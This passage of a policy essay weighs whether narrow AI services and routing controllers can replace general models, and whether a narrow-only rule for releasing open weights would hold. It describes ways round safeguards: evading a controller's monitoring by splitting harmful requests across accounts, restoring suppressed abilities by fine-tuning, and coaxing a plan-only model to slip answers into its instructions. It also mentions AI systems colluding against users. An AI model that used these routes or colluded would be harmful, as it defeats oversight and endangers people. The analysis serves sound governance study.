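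Loading many files together also slows the search. If each domain offers 20 possible actions at every step, there are 3.2 million sequences of five actions within one domain. Thirty domains together offer 600 actions at every step, which gives about 24 million times as many five-action sequences. Good planners avoid trying most of them. TESS, for example, estimates how close a state is to the goal by counting the conditions it doesn't yet meet. TESS also uses a language model to rule out irrelevant actions, and a set of planners would need a less computationally demanding way to decide which domain files to load.

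### A person in charge

If the user does the planning and the models only execute, premise 4 is false as written, because the broad knowledge comes from a human rather than a model. The shop owner knows some things that no model in the pool does, such as the shop's profit per unit and how much risk is acceptable. The owner would also notice at once that 75 bottles a year was absurd.

A person in charge can also lack relevant knowledge. An owner who has never signed a supply contract may not think to look for a minimum purchase, and could easily ask the translator for a summary, read that the terms are "unchanged", and renew. A checklist written by a lawyer would help, and the owner would then be carrying out a fixed workflow. A formal planner could also order the steps, leaving the person to state the goal. The game testers do roughly this when they describe in a sentence what a test should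 achieve.

The main drawback is the time it takes. If a request needs five model calls and the owner spends two minutes preparing each one and reading the result, the request takes at least ten minutes, however fast the models are. A hundred such requests would take almost 17 hours. The owner and the narrow models can together do things that neither could do alone, but the combination isn't an assistant in the usual sense, because the owner does the work that an assistant should save.

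### General intelligence as a system of services

The most ambitious alternative is Eric Drexler's system of AI services. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that a system has everything people mean by general intelligence if it can apply an indefinitely wide range of skills and develop new ones when needed, even if those skills are spread across many services and no single service is general.

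The argument begins with how people organise difficult work. A company that makes chemicals needs expertise in organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Nobody masters all four or needs to, because most of what a chemist knows is irrelevant to the accounts. Someone has to coordinate the specialists, but Drexler thought this job has only limited overlap with the specialists' knowledge. If so, a coordinator of AI services could also be a specialist.

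He also pointed to a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sends fragments of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands. The networks learned to handle different aspects of grammar and meaning during training, without anyone assigning them specialities. This suggests that dividing labour can be efficient even when a task seems indivisible.

The second part of the argument is about how to match a request to the right service. Drexler pictured a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service is a tile covering the tasks it can do, with larger tiles for broader services. A computer can represent positions in this space with vectors, much as learned routers do, and choose the service nearest to the task. The Future of Humanity Institute report cites a method that finds the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds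 on one processor, so the number of services wouldn't be a serious obstacle. Designers could also fix some matches in advance, as in a workflow.

The third part deals with gaps between the tiles. Suppose the shop owner's contract is in Galician and the pool has no Galician translator. The nearest service translates Portuguese, a closely related language. A service that builds services could collect Galician text and use it to retrain a copy of the Portuguese translator. If this took ten hours, the first user would have to wait, but averaged over 1,000 later requests the time would come to only 36 seconds each. Drexler called such a service a "broad but high-latency tile". As a further fallback, he imagined broader and more resource-intensive services that do AI research and could fill gaps that retraining can't.

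The strongest version of the position requires only that the system can match tasks to skills and create the skills it lacks, so the pool of narrow models need not contain every skill in advance. This answers the objection that a collection of narrow services will always encounter requests that none of them can handle.

### Are the coordinating services narrow?

Companies are weaker evidence than they seem, because every chemist, accountant and manager is a person with broad knowledge. A chemist can read a budget, notice that it omits the cost of waste disposal, and say so. Companies show that people with general ability gain by specialising, but not that a coordinator without general ability could run a group of specialists who also lack it. The translation system does have narrow parts, but its designers trained the manager and the small networks together on a single task.

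Matching by similarity is a narrow task, but narrow tasks can require broad knowledge, and this one may depend on vectors that encode it. Matching also only selects a tile. The renewal question is close to other questions about contracts, but no tile in the shop owner's pool covers it, so choosing the nearest one would send the whole question to the clause finder. Something must first turn the question into tasks that the tiles do cover. Drexler expected high-level services to do this by delegating to narrower ones, but that description doesn't show that they can do it with narrow knowledge.

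The services that build other services are even harder to call narrow. Retraining a translator for Galician is a well-defined job, because the gap has a name and there is text to train on. In the shop owner's plan, by contrast, something would have to work out that the pool had no way to compare obligations with forecasts before anything could build a service to do it, and the planner lacked that knowledge in the first place. Drexler described these service-building services as broad. He added that they would themselves delegate to services that recommend a design or choose a training method, but the service that decides what to build still has to understand what is missing.

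Drexler's later work makes clear that he wasn't trying to keep the parts narrow. In an essay on what he calls open agencies, he divides a large project, such as building a factory, into roles. Some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and people choose a plan with the models' help. Other AI systems then carry it out in small steps, with budgets and deadlines, while separate systems monitor the results. Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that large models of any capability could fill any or all of the roles. In a comment elsewhere, he suggested that a single language model could play many of them if prompted differently for each.

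He argued against the idea that advanced AI must be a single agent with its own long-term goals. A system of services that used a general model in several roles would still count as a success for him, as long as no model controlled the whole system. Such a system wouldn't be a counterexample to premise 4.

### Expert Orchestration

A more recent proposal, *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025), looks closer to one. It argues that developers should use the thousands of specialised models already available instead of trying to make one model best at everything, an approach it calls Expert Orchestration. "Judge" models would rate the others on qualities such as factual accuracy, legality and bias, and routers would use the ratings and the user's preferences to pick a model for each query. A user with a legal question could, for instance, give priority to legal soundness and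 see which specialist the system had chosen. The lead authors work for Martian, a company that sells model routing, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Some of their reasons are good. A specialist is easier to test because it accepts a smaller range of inputs, and repairing it doesn't damage the system's other skills. But most of their evidence for better performance is about routers that choose among general language models, and later comparisons found that these routers often fail to beat a simple baseline.

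They also appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent voters is more reliable than one voter if each is right more often than not. With five judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if each is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 32% of the time. Narrow judges could easily fall below half on a subject outside their training. Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes aren't independent.

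Quirke and colleagues give decomposition little attention, assigning it to "specialized project models". Supervisor models would review the resulting plans, and other models would estimate their cost. They don't say what knowledge a project model would need to plan for any request. They include general models in the pool and accept that many specialists would be adapted from general ones. Expert Orchestration is therefore a proposal for using general models more selectively, and it has little bearing on whether a system could do without them.

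### Soares's dilemma

The sharpest objection to dividing intelligence among services comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It first appeared in Soares (2022), *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, a post of imagined conversations with other researchers, but people often quote it without the source. The lines given to "Imaginary Eric" are Soares's guess at Drexler's view, and he warns that the imagined speakers may misrepresent the real ones. The reply to Imaginary Eric is Soares's own opinion.

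That reply poses a dilemma for developers who split a system into separate services. Soares expects that either they will "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", leaving services too weak to matter, or they will end up with "enough AGI in one of your siloes" to bring back the whole problem of alignment. AGI is artificial general intelligence, and alignment means making a capable system pursue the goals its developers intend. Soares was asking whether services could make the world safe from dangerous AI, which is a much harder job than advising a shop. But the dilemma also applies to controllers, because a routed system either can't handle unfamiliar requests or has some part that is general.

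A related proposal, davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, resembles formal planning on a very large scale. AI services would help write a mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world, and people would review it much as programmers review code. Another component would then search for a plan, and a checker would prove that the plan meets stated safety conditions according to the model. davidad, who became a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has since replaced this draft with a newer programme.

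In reply to Soares, davidad conceded that the planning component would contain "enough AGI", and relied on the formal specification and the checker to keep it working toward the right objective. People would understand and approve the knowledge in the world model, but the planning would still require a very capable system.

In his reply, Drexler called the speaker "GTP-Nate", as if a language model imitating Soares had written the objection, but the original post shows that Soares wrote it himself. Drexler answered that the objection confused the services model with a separate argument about whether very capable AI systems would collude against their users. He thought collusion was fragile under conditions that developers can easily create, and wrote that "there's no assumption that intelligence must be limited". This is a fair defence of his position, but it rejects only the idea that services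 must be weak, so one or more of them could still be general.

Neither reply, then, offers a broadly capable system with only narrow parts. Soares states an expectation without arguing for it, so the passage doesn't prove that such a system is impossible. The dilemma also leaves out systems such as formal planners. A planner with good files for 30 domains could handle many unforeseen requests by combining actions in new ways, though neither the files nor the search algorithm would be intelligent alone. Within those domains, it would be useful without a general model in charge. If the shop owner asked about something in none of the files, it would fail in the way Soares expects until a person or a general model wrote a file for it.

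## What follows for releasing only narrow models openly

Formal planners and workflow libraries can do part of a controller's job, but only within the subjects their designers foresaw. Even if a controller for open-ended requests must be general, it takes further premises to conclude that a narrow-only tier fails because regulators must either do without open general assistants or allow a general model to be released openly. The strength of that argument also depends on the exact rule, and published proposals are more complex than a narrow-only tier.

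### Rules that treat narrow and general models differently

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* sorts AI systems by autonomy (acting without much human oversight), generality (the range of tasks) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published a very similar scheme in February 2025 that counts how many of the three a system has to a high degree.

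| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Official approval of a numerical bound on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Certified mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including an off switch |
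| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition in Tier 4 would last until an international agreement lifted it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, so it belongs in Tier 1 and needs an audit. The scheme can therefore require scrutiny of a narrow model and allow the open release of a general one.

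The institute wants audits by authorities in every country where people can use the system. For a model that anyone can download, that means every country, so a literal reading would make open release very hard even for AlphaFold. The tiers have no separate rule for open weights. Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models from safety criteria, and would have assessors assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. He would probably also put an expert virology model in a higher tier, even if it were narrow and couldn't act on its own.

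A rule in Aguirre's essay covers combined systems because it caps the total compute behind each output at 10²⁷ FLOP, including the training of every network that could have affected that output. Suppose five specialists took 10²⁴ FLOP each to train and the controller is Qwen3-8B, which took 1.8 × 10²⁴. An answer that used all six would have about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP behind it, less than a hundredth of the cap. Nearly a thousand such specialists would have to contribute to a single answer to reach the cap, so the rule would stop only systems far larger than a useful one needs to be.

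Other proposals also consider both a model's breadth and its risk. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute support a US licensing system that would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrow AI. In a statement to the US Senate, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute distinguished narrow systems from controllable general-purpose ones, but as a way to classify AI rather than a rule for releasing it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to open-weight models, arguing that people often treat openness as a goal in itself when the conditions for safe release are unclear.

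The Future of Life Institute's *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) calls for secure testing of advanced open-weight systems. It would also make developers legally responsible for taking all reasonable measures to prevent others from retraining their models for illegal activities. The institute's *Governance Scorecard and Framework* (2023) gives credit to proposals that don't exempt open-source models.

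None of these is a strict narrow-only tier, but the strict version is worth testing because it is the simplest rule someone might draw from them.

### What collapse would require

If regulators wrote the rule to prevent open general assistants, the absence of such assistants would be a success. The rule would collapse only if people wanted open general assistants enough to change or evade it, and if a controller needed the kind of generality the rule was meant to keep out of open release.

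Some evidence suggests demand for open models. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that companies worried about their AI bills were moving to cheaper open models. Uber said it had spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months. Amazon (2026) reports that its customers want open weights so they can run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Amazon sells computing to companies that run open models, so it has an interest in this trend.

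However, these customers mainly want low prices and control, and a firm that processes invoices could get both from a narrow model. A narrow-only tier fails to serve people whose requests vary widely and who can't or won't send them to an outside company. A small law firm with confidential files is a likely example. Nobody seems to have measured how large this group is.

The rule would be unusually easy to defeat, because one person could supply everyone else by publishing a good controller's weights. Demand alone wouldn't defeat it, since people want many things that the law denies them.

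The claim about the kind of generality is weaker. The usual fear about open general models is that one could give anybody expert help with any dangerous task, but a controller needs only a little knowledge of many subjects. Qwen3-8B, the base of Orchestrator-8B, could answer very few expert questions without help. If the rule is meant to keep expert help with dangerous work off private computers, such a model is hardly the kind it was meant to restrict.

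### A weak controller with strong specialists

The danger looks different once the controller can call specialists. Under the institute's tier system, a modest chat model may be strong only in generality, and each specialist only in intelligence, which puts them all in Tier 1. Connected, they could form a system that is general, expert in many fields and able to carry out long tasks alone. That would be Tier 3, where the institute requires a mathematical proof of safety. But no developer would have released a Tier 3 system, because the person who connected the parts at home would have built it, and that person is unlikely to submit it for certification.

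The danger a controller adds is the difference between what people can do with it and what they could do with the same specialist models alone. A skilled attacker would mostly gain speed. Someone who knows how to break into company networks can already run one model that finds flaws and another that writes code to exploit them, but doing this by hand for a thousand targets would take weeks. A controller would remove most of that work.

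A novice would gain more, because the controller would also supply the plan. But a weak controller plans long projects badly. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it will get ten steps in a row right about 11% of the time. Everyday requests tend to have fewer steps, so a weak controller should help the shop owner more reliably than it helps a novice with a dangerous project.

This protection fails when an attacker can easily try again and failure does them no harm. With ten independent attempts, an 11% chance of success becomes 68%. Software attacks often allow repeated attempts, while each laboratory attempt takes time and materials. A weak general controller therefore seems a modest risk with most pools of specialists and a serious one with a few. A rule based on inspecting each model separately cannot distinguish between these pools.

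### Keeping the controller on a company's servers

One response is to keep the controller closed and let people reach it over the internet while they run open specialists on their own machines, as HuggingGPT did. The company can refuse requests, improve the controller, and cut off a customer who misuses it. Only narrow models are released openly, and the shop owner still gets a general assistant.

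The owner loses some privacy and independence in return. The controller needs only the owner's question to write a plan, so the photograph and the spreadsheet can stay in the shop. But it can't notice that 75 units a month falls short of 1,200 a year unless it receives both figures. Sharing such data may not matter to a shop, but it might to a hospital or a law firm. The company could also raise its prices or close the service.

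The arrangement can also fail through copying, because someone else could use every plan the company returns to train a controller. Uno-Orchestra's first stage of training used about 61,000 examples from a stronger controller. At one cent per plan, that many would cost 610 dollars. The imitator would still need a base model with broad knowledge, so copying is a serious threat only while such models can be downloaded.

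Monitoring can also miss misuse. The company sees requests for plans but not what the specialists do afterwards, and a user could split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests sent from several accounts.

### An exception for weak controllers

Regulators could instead allow open weights for general controllers below some capability limit. People would get a private assistant that works offline, and the strongest general models would stay closed. Toh and Jain's scheme is similar in that it would open small models of limited capability for education. This approach would be more complicated, because regulators would have to choose a limit and test every controller against it.

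A test of the controller alone would miss most of what the full system can do, because a weak model like Orchestrator-8B can direct a pool of much stronger models. Regulators could test each controller with a standard set of strong specialists, but the result would go out of date as better specialists appeared.

Aguirre's proposals on liability show how hard it is to define weakness. He would make developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems liable for harm even without fault, but would exempt those whose systems are weak, meaning roughly below expert human level at their intended tasks. A controller's intended task is delegation, so one that knew little about most subjects but delegated better than any human manager would not be weak by this definition. Aguirre would also exempt systems that used little compute, with a threshold of at most 10²⁶ FLOP. Training Qwen3-8B took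 less than a fiftieth of that, so a small controller could be exempt however well it delegated.

The limit would also have to account for training after release. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can open weight models ever be safe* that people can fine-tune open weights for almost any application, from customer service to automated cyberattack. A controller that passes by a small margin might exceed the limit a month later. Regulators could require a wide margin, or seriously try to improve each controller before testing it, but either approach would exclude some controllers that are useful and fairly safe.

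### A controller that outputs only plans

A developer could train a general model to output only plans and calls to other models, then release it as a narrow one. If someone asked it directly for a poem or a diagnosis, it would return a plan for getting one. This would comply with the wording of the narrow-only rule and give users an open controller. The controller would be less convenient to use, because it couldn't write the final reply and even trivial questions would need another model.

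The weakness of releasing only narrow models openly is that training can hide an ability without removing it. According to *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on a narrower range of data changes a model's outputs quickly, but the internal representations behind its old abilities wear away slowly, through noise that builds up over many updates. In the meantime, the model no longer shows an ability but still has most of the representations behind it. This would explain why other researchers have recovered suppressed abilities with different prompts or from a model's internal states. The analysis covers training on examples but not reinforcement learning, which developers often use for controllers.

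In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) restored general abilities directly. They fine-tuned two open base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on each of 12 specialised datasets separately. They then added a small side network that uses the fine-tuned model's internal states to correct the last of them before the model generates its next word. A gate strengthens the correction for general prompts and weakens it for specialised ones.

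For the main test, the researchers trained side networks for nine of the specialists built on each base. They then trained another network to generate a repair from the differences between a specialist's internal states and its base's on 150 general prompts. This network produced repairs for the remaining three specialists without further training on them. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on 15 general tests and kept 99.5% of their specialised performance. Each repair increased the number of parameters by about 0.13%.

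Two facts make the result less alarming. The method compares the specialist with its original base model, so anyone who can apply it could use the base instead. The specialists also lost general ability as a side effect, whereas a developer could try to remove it on purpose. The experiment therefore shows that general ability is easy to recover after ordinary specialisation, but not that deliberate removal must fail.

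Deliberately removing knowledge from a controller is awkward because the controller needs much of the same knowledge to plan as to answer questions. A model that no longer knows about supply contracts can't explain them, but it also can't plan to look for a minimum purchase. The developer can suppress only the question-answering behaviour without harming planning, and that behaviour is what people can restore most easily. If 10 million tokens of ordinary questions and answers were enough to restore it in an 8-billion-parameter controller, the training would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or less than an hour and a half on a graphics processor sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second.

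A developer might do better by removing expert detail and keeping the outline of each subject. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried something similar with its general model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Filtering one subject reduced the ability but came nowhere near removing it, perhaps because hacking draws on general programming skill.

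Users might not even need to retrain a plan-only controller. If it can write instructions to other models in plain English, a user may be able to get it to put the answer in the instruction. The developer could replace free text with a fixed list of commands, but this would reduce quality somewhat. Conductor did worse on programming problems when it couldn't write its own instructions.

### Leaving users to combine the tools

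Regulators could also accept that there will be no open controller. Users would choose each specialist themselves and pass results from one to the next. This preserves the rule completely and keeps a person involved at every step, as Aguirre wants for composite systems. But it takes users more time, and it favours people who already know what to look for in a contract.

People would probably soon automate the arrangement by turning good sequences of steps into scripts and sharing them. Others could ask a closed general model to write thousands of such scripts, or domain files for a formal planner. A rule about weights wouldn't apply to these files because they aren't models with weights. The scripts still wouldn't cover many unusual requests, so the resulting system would be less capable than a general assistant but much more capable than a set of separate tools.

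### General models that anyone can already download

All four responses assume that the rule can keep general models closed, but several strong ones are already open. Moonshot AI promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters.

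The French company Mistral describes its Large 4, from October 2026, as an open-weight model that follows instructions, reasons and acts as an agent. It accepts images, sound and files and can call outside tools. These abilities cover most of the mechanical work of a controller. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December.

Amazon compared all three with leading closed models. The table shows some of its results, and higher scores are better. The first four tests are public, and the last is Amazon's own.

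| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 89.0 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 87.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

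Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo match or beat these two closed models on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA. They remain far behind on scientific work and very long tasks, where good planning probably matters most. But none of the three needs to be the best available controller to defeat the tier, because all are much more capable than the 8-billion-parameter models that have already directed large pools.

A rule adopted now could not recall weights already released, but regulators would still have some practical influence over the use of very large models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about 2,800 gigabytes of memory, far more than a shop's computer has. Most people would have to use it through a hosting company, which a government could order to stop offering it. An 8-billion-parameter controller takes about 8 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop, so nobody could withdraw it in practice.

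### New specialists under an old controller

Suppose regulators banned the open release of new general models but still allowed narrow ones. People could still add new specialists to a pool directed by a controller released before the ban. The controller would need some way to get information about what the new models do. This seems manageable, because Orchestrator-8B worked well with models that were not in its training, at least when they were of familiar kinds.

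Planning would limit the system more than the specialists' skill would, because good specialists seldom make up for a bad plan. If the controller plans well 60% of the time, improving the specialists' success rate from 70% to 95% would raise the system's from 42% to 57%, and even perfect specialists could not raise it above 60%. The open system would improve for a while and then level off, while closed systems with better planners moved further ahead.

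That ceiling could rise, however, because people can keep training an old controller. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more training after the initial stage, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The extra training raised its score on the company's own test of long programming tasks from 55.95% to 61.2%. Few outsiders could afford training on that scale, but a small model can learn to delegate from a few thousand requests, as DeOrch's planner did.

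A rule that allows only narrow models to be released openly would have to settle whether a retrained copy of an old general model counts as a new release. If it does, regulators must police thousands of small modifications that people can make at home. If it doesn't, open controllers will keep improving. New narrow models could also take over some of the planning. A model that plans only contract reviews would pass as narrow, and an old controller that plans them badly could hand it that part of the shop owner's request.

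Capable controllers are already public, so regulators have more influence over specialist models than over controllers. A narrow-only tier gives up that influence because it allows the release of every specialist. Aguirre's treatment of virology models would preserve it. A translator or a sales forecaster adds little danger to any routed system, while an expert model of viruses or software flaws could add a great deal. Regulators can still decide whether to release such a model before anyone connects it to a controller.
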